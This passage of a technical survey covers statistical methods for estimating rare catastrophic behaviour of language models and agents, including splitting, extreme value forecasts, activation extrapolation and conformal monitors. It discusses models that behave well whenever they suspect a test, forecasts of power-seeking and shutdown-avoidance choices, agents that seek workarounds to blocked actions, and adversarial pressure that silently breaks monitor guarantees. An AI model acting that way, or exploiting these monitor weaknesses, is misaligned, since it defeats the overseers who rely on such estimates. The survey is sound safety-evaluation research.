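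The later stages don't help find the second route, since all their runs start from a permission error. Repeating the study doesn't help much either, because ten repeats have a 91% chance of all missing that route, and their estimates would then be similar but wrong. Unless we assume something about such routes, 1,000 first-stage episodes can only put an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on their combined probability.

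If the tester prepares the starting point of each stage by hand, the estimate can be too low on average. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark et al., 2024) studied an earlier proposal of this kind, the milestone method, which breaks a task into subtasks and combines the agent's success rates on them to estimate how often it completes the whole task. The paper found that the method reduced variance compared with direct sampling but underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks because its assumptions were too restrictive. In a test for catastrophic actions, the same error would make an agent look safer than it is.

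This has two likely causes. An agent may succeed by a route that the milestones leave out, or it may behave differently at a milestone it reached by itself than at one where a tester placed it. An agent that went looking for a forbidden credential might use it 30% of the time, while one that a tester placed next to the same credential might use it 3% of the time. Using the 3% figure would make the estimated rate ten times too low. Splitting avoids this second problem by restarting only from states that the agent reached by itself.

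As with importance sampling, recorded failures can reveal routes that the levels miss. If a failure's score stayed at zero until the final command, the levels don't cover its route.

### Splitting text as the model writes it

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that keeps some low-scoring samples. Many outputs start with equal weights, and the original model extends them all. At each checkpoint, the method groups outputs that seem to have similar prospects of becoming harmful. It then copies or drops outputs until each group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its members. A group of ten outputs with 1% of the weight might become 250 outputs with 0.004% each. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful outputs at the end. It is unbiased for any grouping,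 but a poor grouping makes it less precise.

In one test, a small model trained on children's stories continued a prompt about a girl and a cabinet. The event was a story that a classifier rated as highly toxic. Each method had a budget of 14,336 samples. The row for direct sampling was calculated from the reference probability.

| Method | Average estimate and standard deviation (× 10⁻⁵) | Studies that estimated zero |
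|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 ± 2.94 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo (trained steering) | 1.37 ± 4.31 | 12.5% |
| Activation steering (Angell and colleagues) | 1.67 ± 3.72 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 2.14 ± 7.00 | 91.2% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score | 1.86 ± 4.79 | 5.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations, then by toxicity score | 1.29 ± 2.00 | 2.9% |

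The reference value comes from about a million direct samples and corresponds to only 13 toxic stories, so it is too rough to rank the methods by their averages, and the standard deviations are more informative. Only the last version was more precise than direct sampling, and it would need about half as many samples for the same precision. Grouping by the toxicity score alone almost always found toxic stories but gave a less precise estimate than direct sampling. When a story has barely begun, the score is a poor guide to how it will develop, whereas the model's activations can already indicate this.

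Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on larger models. For the three categories they report in most detail for Llama-3.1-8B, the last version's estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 14% to 26%, less than those of the two steering methods. But the reference probabilities were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that 1,024 ordinary answers would contain about 3 to 39 harmful ones.

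The versions that used activations have a clearer advantage when the definition of the event changes after the test. When the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold for another story prompt and reused the old samples, the two steering methods underestimated the new probability by about 60%. The versions that used activations stayed within 3%, because their samples still represented the original model's whole range of outputs. This would help a tester who learns from an incident that the original definition was too narrow.

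### Changing complete outputs

Splitting can also work with complete samples, by making a random change to each copy and keeping it only if a suitable rule allows it. A sequence of such changes is a *Markov chain*. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use one without splitting levels. They cut a completed text at a random point and have the model rewrite everything after it. If the new text has a higher score, the chain moves to it. If its score is lower by d, the chain moves with probability e^(−bd), where b is the strength of the bias. With b = 0.5, a text that scores six points lower is accepted 5% of the time. They run chains at several strengths, combine them with ordinary samples and reweight the results to remove the bias.

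They applied this to a small story model to estimate how often its text would be very hard to read. With the same budget of about 400 million tokens, the chains reached scores orders of magnitude rarer than direct sampling could. But for some of the rarest scores, doubling the length of the chains changed the estimate by nearly 100%. Many of the stories rated least readable were largely one syllable repeated dozens of times, rather than difficult prose. The readability formula counts such a string as a very long word. A chain that favours a rough score for dangerous behaviour could similarly collect outputs that score highly without being dangerous.

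When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with verified probabilities, it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They were promoting a rival method, but their explanation is plausible: small changes to one text may never lead to a very different text that also contains the event. Dorman and colleagues themselves warn that the chain needs a score with many possible values, and that a strong bias can leave it stuck on a single extreme text.

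### Searching over inputs

Some versions of splitting look for rare inputs instead of rare outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely next token. Its method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting, scores the model's final-layer activations by the target token's lead over the highest-ranked other token. At each level, the method drops the activations with the lowest scores, copies the others and moves the copies slightly, using a gradient to keep them close to typical activations.

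They tested splitting on models with one, two and four layers, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Methods that searched over text often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and so estimated zero. Splitting mostly avoided this and had less overall bias than the best earlier method based on activations, which tended to overestimate. But its accuracy varied more from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low. Which method ranks first depends on how heavily the scoring rule penalises underestimates.

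The splitting runs on a simplified statistical model of the activations, so its estimates can be wrong even with unlimited samples. Some of the activations it reaches may also not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu call the results diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, which needs only a model's responses. It converts 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a second, usually smaller, model. It then alters the numbers slightly and keeps a change if the response still reaches the current level. At each level, it keeps the top 10% of 1,000 prompts and generates 900 new ones.

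The study measured excessively long responses and endless repetition, which are costly but not catastrophic. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the successive levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About 335 of the last 1,000 responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000, from 3,700 responses. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

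In four configurations, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only within the range of those comparisons. They warn that the probabilities don't describe real use, since no user writes prompts this way. Changing the model that supplied the vocabulary changed some estimates by a factor of nearly 60.

Response length is also an unusually convenient score, because a response has to pass 8,118 tokens before it can reach 20,000. Deleting a database has no comparable built-in measure of progress. None of these four studies tested an agent with tools, so we don't yet know how well splitting would work on one. A tester who has a good score but can't restart the agent partway can instead extrapolate from the highest scores in ordinary runs.

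## Extrapolating from observed behaviour to the unobserved tail

Engineers with 50 years of river records can estimate the height of a flood that comes once in 1,000 years. They measure how quickly floods become rarer as they get higher, and extend the trend. A tester can do something similar with an agent that has never taken the catastrophic action, if each run is scored by how close the agent came to it. The method can use ordinary runs, without a proposal distribution or restarted episodes. But the estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the data, which the tester can't confirm from the data.

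### The statistics of extremes

*Extreme value theory* describes how the largest values in a sample behave. Its central result is that high tails have only a few possible shapes. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, give the version for values above a high threshold u. For most familiar distributions, the amount by which a score X exceeds u roughly follows a *generalised Pareto distribution*:

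P(X − u > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + γx/σ)^(−1/γ).

The scale σ measures how spread out the high scores are, and the shape γ measures how heavy the tail is. If γ is positive, scores far above the threshold are fairly common. If γ is negative, there is a highest possible score. At γ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), so scores become about 2.7 times rarer with each increase of σ.

A matching law covers the maximum of n independent scores. If a share S(x) of all scores exceeds x, the chance that none of the n does is about e^(−nS(x)), just as the chance of a clean record is about e^(−np). Putting the formula above into S(x) and rescaling gives

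P(maximum ≤ x) ≈ exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)),

the *generalised extreme value distribution*. With γ = 0 it becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the *Gumbel distribution*. If the scores are correlated, the extremal index also enters the formula.

To extrapolate, the tester estimates σ and γ from the scores above the threshold. If a share s₀ of tasks exceeds u, the level that a smaller share s exceeds is about

u + (σ/γ) × [(s₀/s)^γ − 1],

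or u + σ ln(s₀/s) when γ = 0. Going from the top 1% of tasks to the top 0.001% adds 6.9σ if γ is 0, but 14.9σ if γ is 0.2 and only 3.7σ if γ is −0.2. With ten scores above the threshold, the usual estimate of γ has a standard error of about 0.3, so the data can't tell these cases apart. A lower threshold provides more scores, but they come from more ordinary tasks, which may follow a different pattern.

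### A line through the ten riskiest tasks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, avoid estimating γ by choosing a score for which they assume it is zero. Their *Gumbel-tail method* starts from the elicitation probability of each task, which can be above zero even if the task has never produced the event. It has four steps:

1. Draw m tasks from the target population and measure the elicitation probability q of each.
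2. Convert each q into the score ψ = −ln(−ln q).
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share of tasks that score at least as high as the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares against the scores, and extend it to rarer tasks.

The straight line follows from γ = 0, because the logarithm of e^(−x/σ) is −x/σ. The double logarithm stretches probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, so extending the line never gives a probability above 1. Jones and colleagues chose the double logarithm partly by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls linearly with the logarithm of computing power. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but doesn't prove that it holds.

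Suppose that the top 1% of tasks have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. In a sample of 1,000 tasks, these thresholds are roughly the tenth-highest value and the highest. Their scores are −ln 13.8 = −2.63 and −ln 9.21 = −2.22, so making tasks ten times rarer adds 0.41 to the score, which is the same as multiplying −ln q by two thirds. Extending the line changes the exponent of ten from −4 to −2.67 and then to −1.78, which gives thresholds of about 2 × 10⁻³ for the top 0.01% of tasks and 1.7 × 10⁻² for the top 0.001%.

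The line also implies an overall rate of about 1.3 in a million, the average of its predicted elicitation probabilities over all tasks. More than 90% of that comes from the riskiest 0.1% of tasks, and a sample of 1,000 contains only about one of those. By the rule of three, running each of the 1,000 tasks once without a failure would give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000, more than 2,000 times higher than the estimate. However, the estimate assumes the line is right, while the bound requires no assumption about the tail.

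The forecast is very sensitive to the highest points. The next table keeps the top 1% at 10⁻⁶ and changes only the value for the top 0.1%.

| Top 0.1% of tasks | Forecast for the top 0.01% | Forecast for the top 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁻³ | 3.2 × 10⁻² | 0.18 |

Fitting ten points instead of two helps little. If all ten lie on the original line and the highest then moves from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, the forecast for the top 0.001% rises from 1.7% to 14%. The highest point is far from the other nine, so it strongly influences the slope.

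Measuring the elicitation probabilities can also take many runs. In this example, seeing the event ten times on the tenth-riskiest task would take about 10 million. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by writing one harmful answer for each topic and computing the model's exact probability of giving it, which takes a single pass through the model. This understates the chance of harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. An agent's episode has no comparable fixed answer, so a tester would need importance sampling or a very large number of runs.

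### Forecasts for 90,000 queries

The main experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 generated queries on each. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic trained them. As a log-normal baseline, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores rather than only the highest ten.

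In a second set of experiments, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the same model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

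| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the fixed harmful answer | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability of giving a key harmful word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one fixed harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned choice the likelier one | 1.05 | 4.10 |

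The Gumbel-tail method was clearly better than the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. Its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Larger samples reduced the average error, which was between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000 queries, depending on the number of queries to forecast.

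The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. That is good for a best guess, and overestimating is safer than underestimating. But a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts would need a large safety margin to serve as bounds.

The very small errors for power-seeking and similar choices are less impressive than they look, because the model had only two options and the sample often already contained system prompts under which it probably chose the misaligned one. When the sample contained no such prompts, the error for the highest probability rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. For averages over ten random questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it does when it has tools.

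A smaller experiment replaced the fixed answers with repeated sampling. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 100 to 500 answers to each query, and the experiment counted any answer that contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for using the highest probability in the sample. Repeated sampling comes closer to measuring what a tester wants to know, but at this scale it can't measure elicitation probabilities much below 1 in 100.

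### What later tests found

These experiments used models from 2024, and the test queries came from the same generator as the queries being forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real prompts from WildChat that carried a "toxic" label. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

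Their analysis separates the error into three parts. The first is noise from using only a few high scores, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. The second arises when the true tail curves away from the line, making the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than the line and too high if it is lighter. The third arises when deployment includes a rare kind of task missing from the sample, which always makes the forecast too low. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries on a topic from one set of instructions, so their samples probably missed fewer rare kinds of query than a sample of real prompts would.

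Schwarzer and Niekum also trained models to be easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the forecasts' squared error by a factor of about 60. The training needs safeguards, because a model can become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In one run without the main safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5.

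Where Jones and colleagues used fixed answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. From 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, they accurately predicted the highest elicitation probability in the other 70%. This was an easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both. The result supports using better estimates for each task but provides little evidence about forecasts a thousand times beyond the sample.

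### Blending in a less safe model

A tester can also extrapolate across versions of a model instead of across tasks. In the Qwen 3 4B experiment described under importance sampling, the researchers combined the original model with a copy whose refusal direction they had removed. At each token, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, or *logit*. The blend uses

α × (original model's logit) + (1 − α) × (modified model's logit),

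so α = 1 is the original model and α = 0 the modified one. As α rises, harmful answers become rarer. For answers that are harmful less than half the time, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line. If the rate is 30% at α = 0.4, 3% at 0.6 and 0.3% at 0.8, the line gives 0.03% for the original model, which the tester never has to sample.

To save runs, the researchers first took ten answers from each of a series of blends to find where the rate of harmful answers reached 50%. They then moved back towards the original model, taking more answers at each step, and stopped at the first blend that produced no harmful answer. This method was as good as direct sampling at identifying the prompts most likely to produce a harmful answer, and it needed up to 30 times fewer answers.

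The stopping rule probably biases the estimated probabilities upwards. If a blend has a true rate of 0.3% and the tester takes 100 answers, there is a 26% chance that at least one is harmful, in which case the recorded rate is at least 1%. If none is harmful, the fit excludes the blend. This bias matters less for ranking prompts than for bounding a rate.

The problem is more serious if the two agents fail in different ways. In the earlier example, the original agent deletes a database by typing a command once in 10 million runs and by calling the cloud provider nine times in 10 million. The modified agent uses the command in half its runs but almost never makes the call. If we treat each deletion as a single choice, the command accounts for most deletions in every blend up to about α = 0.9. Extending a line through those blends to the original agent gives a probability of 1 in 10 million,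 a tenth of the true value. The curve bends near α = 0.9, but by then only about one run in a million ends in a deletion.

### Extrapolating from a model's activations

*Activation extrapolation* fits a probability distribution to the numbers a model computes internally during ordinary runs, then calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the event. Unlike the methods so far, it needs neither measurable elicitation probabilities nor an altered model that fails often.

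Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two versions of this kind of extrapolation with importance sampling over inputs. Each method estimated how often a model would output a particular token. The models were small, with one, two or four layers, and the tokens of each input were drawn independently from one of eight sets of distributions. The models always output their most likely next token, so the only randomness was in the input. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which the researchers had measured with 4.3 billion random inputs.

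The simpler version measures how far the target token's logit is below the highest logit and fits a bell curve to that gap. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits each run's final activations into a part along one direction relevant to the target token and a remainder. It then combines every run's first part with every run's remainder, so 65,000 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but the split only makes them uncorrelated. If high values of both occur together more often than independence implies, the estimate will be too low.

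Both importance sampling methods did better overall than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has an infinite penalty, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Parulekar and Liu object that a tester couldn't do this in practice, because the true probabilities are what the tester is trying to find. In their retest, described under splitting, they skipped this adjustment. Importance sampling's estimates of zero and quadratic logit decomposition's overestimates were both worst for the rarest tokens. For a safety claim, an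 estimate that is too high is usually better than zero.

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, is interested in activation extrapolation despite these results because, unlike importance sampling over inputs, it doesn't require finding an example of failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code with 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the output as random gives that code a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

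The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies this reasoning to a model that deliberately behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such a model might make mistakes too rarely for any search to find one. Even a rough estimate from its internal structure could still show that it is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a harmless model. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active in 1% of runs. If they are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one hidden condition turns on all 20 together, the probability could be as high as 1%. We would most expect such a condition in a model with a concealed plan.

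The most encouraging result so far comes from much simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Without running any inputs, they calculated layer by layer the activations' averages, correlations and departures from a bell curve. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as events became rarer. These results may not carry over to language models, because training gives them far more structure than random weights have.

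### When the trend does not continue

All these methods fail if the danger comes from a situation the sample doesn't contain. Suppose the agent's credentials have expired in one task in 5,000, and in those tasks it deletes a database 80% of the time. A sample of 1,000 tasks has an 82% chance of containing none of them. The ten highest scores then come from other tasks, and the forecast might be 1.3 in a million, as in the worked example. The true rate would be at least 160 in a million. Adding more tasks of the kinds already in the sample wouldn't help, but a single task with expired credentials would reveal the problem.

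An abrupt change of strategy is harder to detect because there may be no near misses. Hilton's imagined model, which behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, could have the same elicitation probabilities as a safe model on every earlier date. Blending it with a less safe copy won't expose the change if the copy also behaves normally until then. Activation extrapolation can fail too, since a feature that is inactive in every run provides no variation to extrapolate from. Finding such a feature would require studying the network's weights, not just its activations in ordinary runs.

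Even when a straight line is exactly the right model, a slope fitted to ten points has a relative standard error of at least 1/√10, or 32%. In the worked example, this error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 0.02% to 15% for the top 0.001% of tasks. With 10,000 tasks and a line fitted to the top 100, the range narrows to about 0.6% to 4%. If many of the top tasks share a template, the true ranges are wider.

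A tester with 10,000 scored tasks can check the line by fitting it to random samples of 1,000 and comparing each forecast with the highest scores among the remaining tasks. If they match poorly, the tester has good reason to reject the forecast. A good match supports the line for tasks about ten times rarer than those in each sample, but a forecast for a million tasks has to extend it another hundredfold. Conformal intervals that rely on a fitted tail also have to assume that the fit holds beyond the data.

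## What conformal methods can and cannot guarantee

Ordinary conformal methods avoid the extra assumption of a fitted tail. Given a set of labelled past cases that resemble the new ones, they turn any score, however crude, into a decision rule with a controlled error rate. But the error rate they can guarantee is never much lower than one divided by the number of those cases.

### From past scores to a threshold

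Suppose a monitor gives every episode a suspicion score, and the company running it wants alarms on at most 1% of harmless episodes. *Split conformal prediction* sets the threshold in three steps:

1. Set aside n harmless episodes that played no part in building the monitor, and score them. This is the *calibration set*.
2. For a target error rate α, find the k-th lowest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
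3. Raise an alarm whenever a new episode scores higher than that.

With 999 episodes and a target of 1%, k is 990. The method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the episodes, including the new one, would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Only ten of those places lie above the 990th calibration score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This limit holds for any monitor, but a bad one misses more of the harmful episodes.

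When a model answers questions, the same steps produce a *prediction set* of all candidate answers whose scores are within the threshold. *Coverage* is how often these sets contain the correct answer.

The rule fails if k is larger than n, because no such score exists. Keeping k at or below n requires

α ≥ 1/(n + 1),

so a 1% target takes at least 99 calibration cases, and a target of one in a million takes 999,999. With fewer, the threshold is infinite by convention, as Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, explain. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that predict when engines need maintenance, had only 50 engines in each half of its calibration data. At a 1% target its threshold was infinite and it never intervened, which satisfies a limit on false alarms perfectly.

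Even with enough cases, the promise is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases and a 1% target, the threshold is the highest calibration score. All 99 scores fall below the true 99th percentile with probability 0.99⁹⁹, so there is a 37% chance that the company ends up with a false alarm rate above 1%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the number of cases needed to keep that chance down to δ:

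n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ = 5%, this is the equation behind the rule of three.

| Target error rate | Cases needed for the average guarantee | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 | 3.0 million |

The last column also needs a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Gao points out that the cases must be independent, and *Learn then Bet* (2026) notes that exchangeability alone does not generally ensure coverage for a particular calibration set. Fifty runs of one task may be exchangeable, but they can all be misleading in the same way.

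### Controlling harm instead of false alarms

*Conformal risk control* extends the method to any loss between 0 and 1 that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. *CARE* (2026), which applies it to invented facts in medical summaries, sets out the rule. The tester picks the least restrictive threshold for which

(total loss on the n calibration cases + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most α. The added 1 treats the new case as a complete failure, which produces the same floor as before.

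*CORA* (2026) uses this rule for agents that operate a phone. A model scores the risk of each action the agent proposes, and the phone carries it out only if the score is low enough. With 999 labelled actions and a 1% limit, the threshold can let through at most nine of the harmful actions among them. With too few calibration cases, the rule has to block every action, which is the opposite of what happened to the engine monitor.

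The limit in *CORA* applies to harmful executed actions as a share of all *proposed* actions, although the paper describes it as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful. If the phone executes only one proposal in five, up to 5% of executed actions could be harmful under a 1% limit.

A 1% limit also doesn't stop rare catastrophic actions. If an agent deletes a database once in 100,000 actions, 999 calibration actions will almost certainly include no deletion, and the rule will let every action through. The guarantee still holds because the agent's deletion rate was already below 1% without a filter. To make the filter block deletions, the company would have to set α below 1 in 100,000, which requires at least 100,000 labelled actions.

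The requirement that the loss move in one direction is also hard to meet for agents. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that many losses of practical interest have no adjustable parameter that moves them in only one direction. An agent that finds an action blocked may look for a workaround, so a stricter filter could lead to more harm. Everything the agent does after the first block also differs from the calibration data.

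### A threshold is not a rate

In all of these methods, the tester chooses the error rate and the data determine the threshold. A safety assessment usually needs the data to determine the rate instead, because the agent is fixed and its rate is unknown.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, runs the conformal method backwards, fixing the answer first and then calculating a "reliability level". The study asks a model each question several times and takes the most frequent answer. The reliability level is the number of calibration questions on which that answer is acceptable, divided by n + 1, where n is the total number of these questions. Despite its resemblance to a conformal guarantee, this level is only a point estimate, and with 82 or 500 questions it overstates the true figure 40% to 47% of the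 time. For a lower bound with 95% confidence, Mouzouni uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the reliability level.

Under exchangeability, the chance of n clean episodes followed by a failure is at most 1/(n + 1), because a single failure is equally likely to come at any of the n + 1 positions. This probability applies to the whole sequence before testing starts, and it would be the same mistake to treat it as a bound on the failure rate of an agent that has already passed. An agent with 10,000 clean episodes could still have a rate above 1 in 10,001, since an agent with twice that rate would pass such a test 14% of the time. The upper bound on its rate is still 3/n.

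### Steps and whole episodes

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasons why exchangeability is hard to justify once a model is in use: users adapt to its earlier answers, its tools create feedback loops, the sources it searches change, and developers update it. The problem is worse within an agent's episode because each step follows from the ones before, so the tenth command in a debugging session, for example, isn't exchangeable with the first.

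We can therefore infer little about a whole episode from a guarantee for each step. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give a counterexample in which confidence is well calibrated at every step but badly calibrated for the whole trajectory. As with the hazard per step, the share of episodes that contain an error depends on how the errors cluster. If each of ten steps has a 1% chance of error, that share can be from 1% to 10%. Gao calculates that ten independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

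The simplest way to handle dependence between steps is to treat the whole episode as the unit. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) flag a sequence if any step crosses the threshold, and they calibrate on complete sequences, so each calibration episode in effect contributes only its most suspicious score. The steps can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the episodes are exchangeable. If episodes in real use run longer than the calibration episodes, they have more chances to cross the threshold and the guarantee fails.

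The alternative is a *union bound*, which adds up the error rates of the individual actions. It holds under any dependence between actions but needs much more calibration data. Keeping the total at 1% over an episode of 1,800 actions allows each action an error rate of 1 in 180,000. That takes about 180,000 calibration cases per action, whereas calibrating on whole episodes takes 99 episodes.

### A two-step security pipeline

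The union bound is still useful when separate teams have built and calibrated the parts of a system and nobody can recalibrate them together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) studies a pipeline of this kind, in which a language model first classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of any attack. Each step has a 5% error budget, so both prediction sets should contain their correct labels at least 90% of the time.

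Across six models and two datasets, they did so 92.7% of the time on average. One of the 12 combinations reached only 89.4%, which an average guarantee allows. This is good evidence that the union bound works in practice, though only for two steps and a 10% error rate.

Li also bounded the error rate of a particular pipeline after calibration, by counting failures in a labelled audit and computing a Clopper–Pearson bound. With audits of 109 or 397 cases, depending on the dataset, the average upper bound was 12.4%, higher than the 10% that the union bound gives without an audit. With 1,376 or 3,500 cases, the average fell to 8.6%, although five of the 12 combinations still had bounds near or above 10%.

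Auditing pairs of steps cannot establish how often a longer chain contains an error, however much data is collected. Li constructs two three-step systems in which every step fails half the time and every pair of steps fails together 27% of the time. One system has at least one error in 73% of its episodes and the other in 96%.

The guarantee failed when Li applied the first step to the other dataset's traffic without recalibrating it. None of the prediction sets contained the correct label, even for models whose top answer was right 78% of the time. These models were less confident on unfamiliar traffic, and no correct answer reached the old threshold. The failure was easy to notice because between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty.

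### Wrong answers from other agents

Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, found a failure that is much harder to notice. They calibrated four open models on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. Coverage fell from 90% to 74% when they asked the same kinds of questions after showing the model a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

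An attacker can concentrate the loss of coverage on questions where the system is least confident. When Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor, coverage fell from 87% to 47% on the questions where the predictor was least confident among those its sets normally still covered. In another test, they applied the pressure only to the 10% of questions on which the system reported the least confidence, which an attacker could pick out without knowing the answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%, so a company monitoring the overall figure might not react.

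Some systems act on their own when the prediction set contains one answer and call a person when it contains several. In 12% of the questions where the pressure had changed the combined predictor's answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer, so such a system would have acted on it. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model tested alone, the figure was 71%.

The experiments used quiz questions and fabricated conversations, and one of the four models kept its 90% coverage when calibrated separately. Still, agents often read text written by other agents, and a calibration set of solo runs doesn't cover that. Hu and Su restored coverage by calibrating under the same pressure, but the prediction sets became so large that the system acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, down from 44.6%.

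### Repairs and what they assume

Weighted conformal methods give more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new one. If only the mix of tasks has changed, each task's weight should be its share of real use divided by its share of the calibration set, and the tester has to know that ratio. In Hu and Su's experiment the questions had not changed, so every weight was 1 and the correction did nothing. Treating the conversation as part of the task would not reliably fix this, because the attacker chooses the conversation and can change it once the tester has estimated the weights.

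Weighting also raises the lowest possible error rate. In the version Pasche and colleagues describe, weights lie between 0 and 1, and this minimum is 1/(1 + Σwᵢ). A thousand old episodes with an average weight of 0.1 count as 100, which raises the minimum from about 0.1% to about 1%.

*Sequential* methods use bets instead of assuming exchangeability. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) considers a model that its owner keeps training during use. A program checks every answer, and at most a share α of the released answers may fail the check. The method runs a separate e-process, the betting measure introduced earlier, for each of 15 confidence thresholds. Among the answers a threshold would release, each one that passes the check raises its e-process and each one that fails lowers it. The method then uses the most permissive threshold whose e-process is high enough, and releases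 nothing until there is one.

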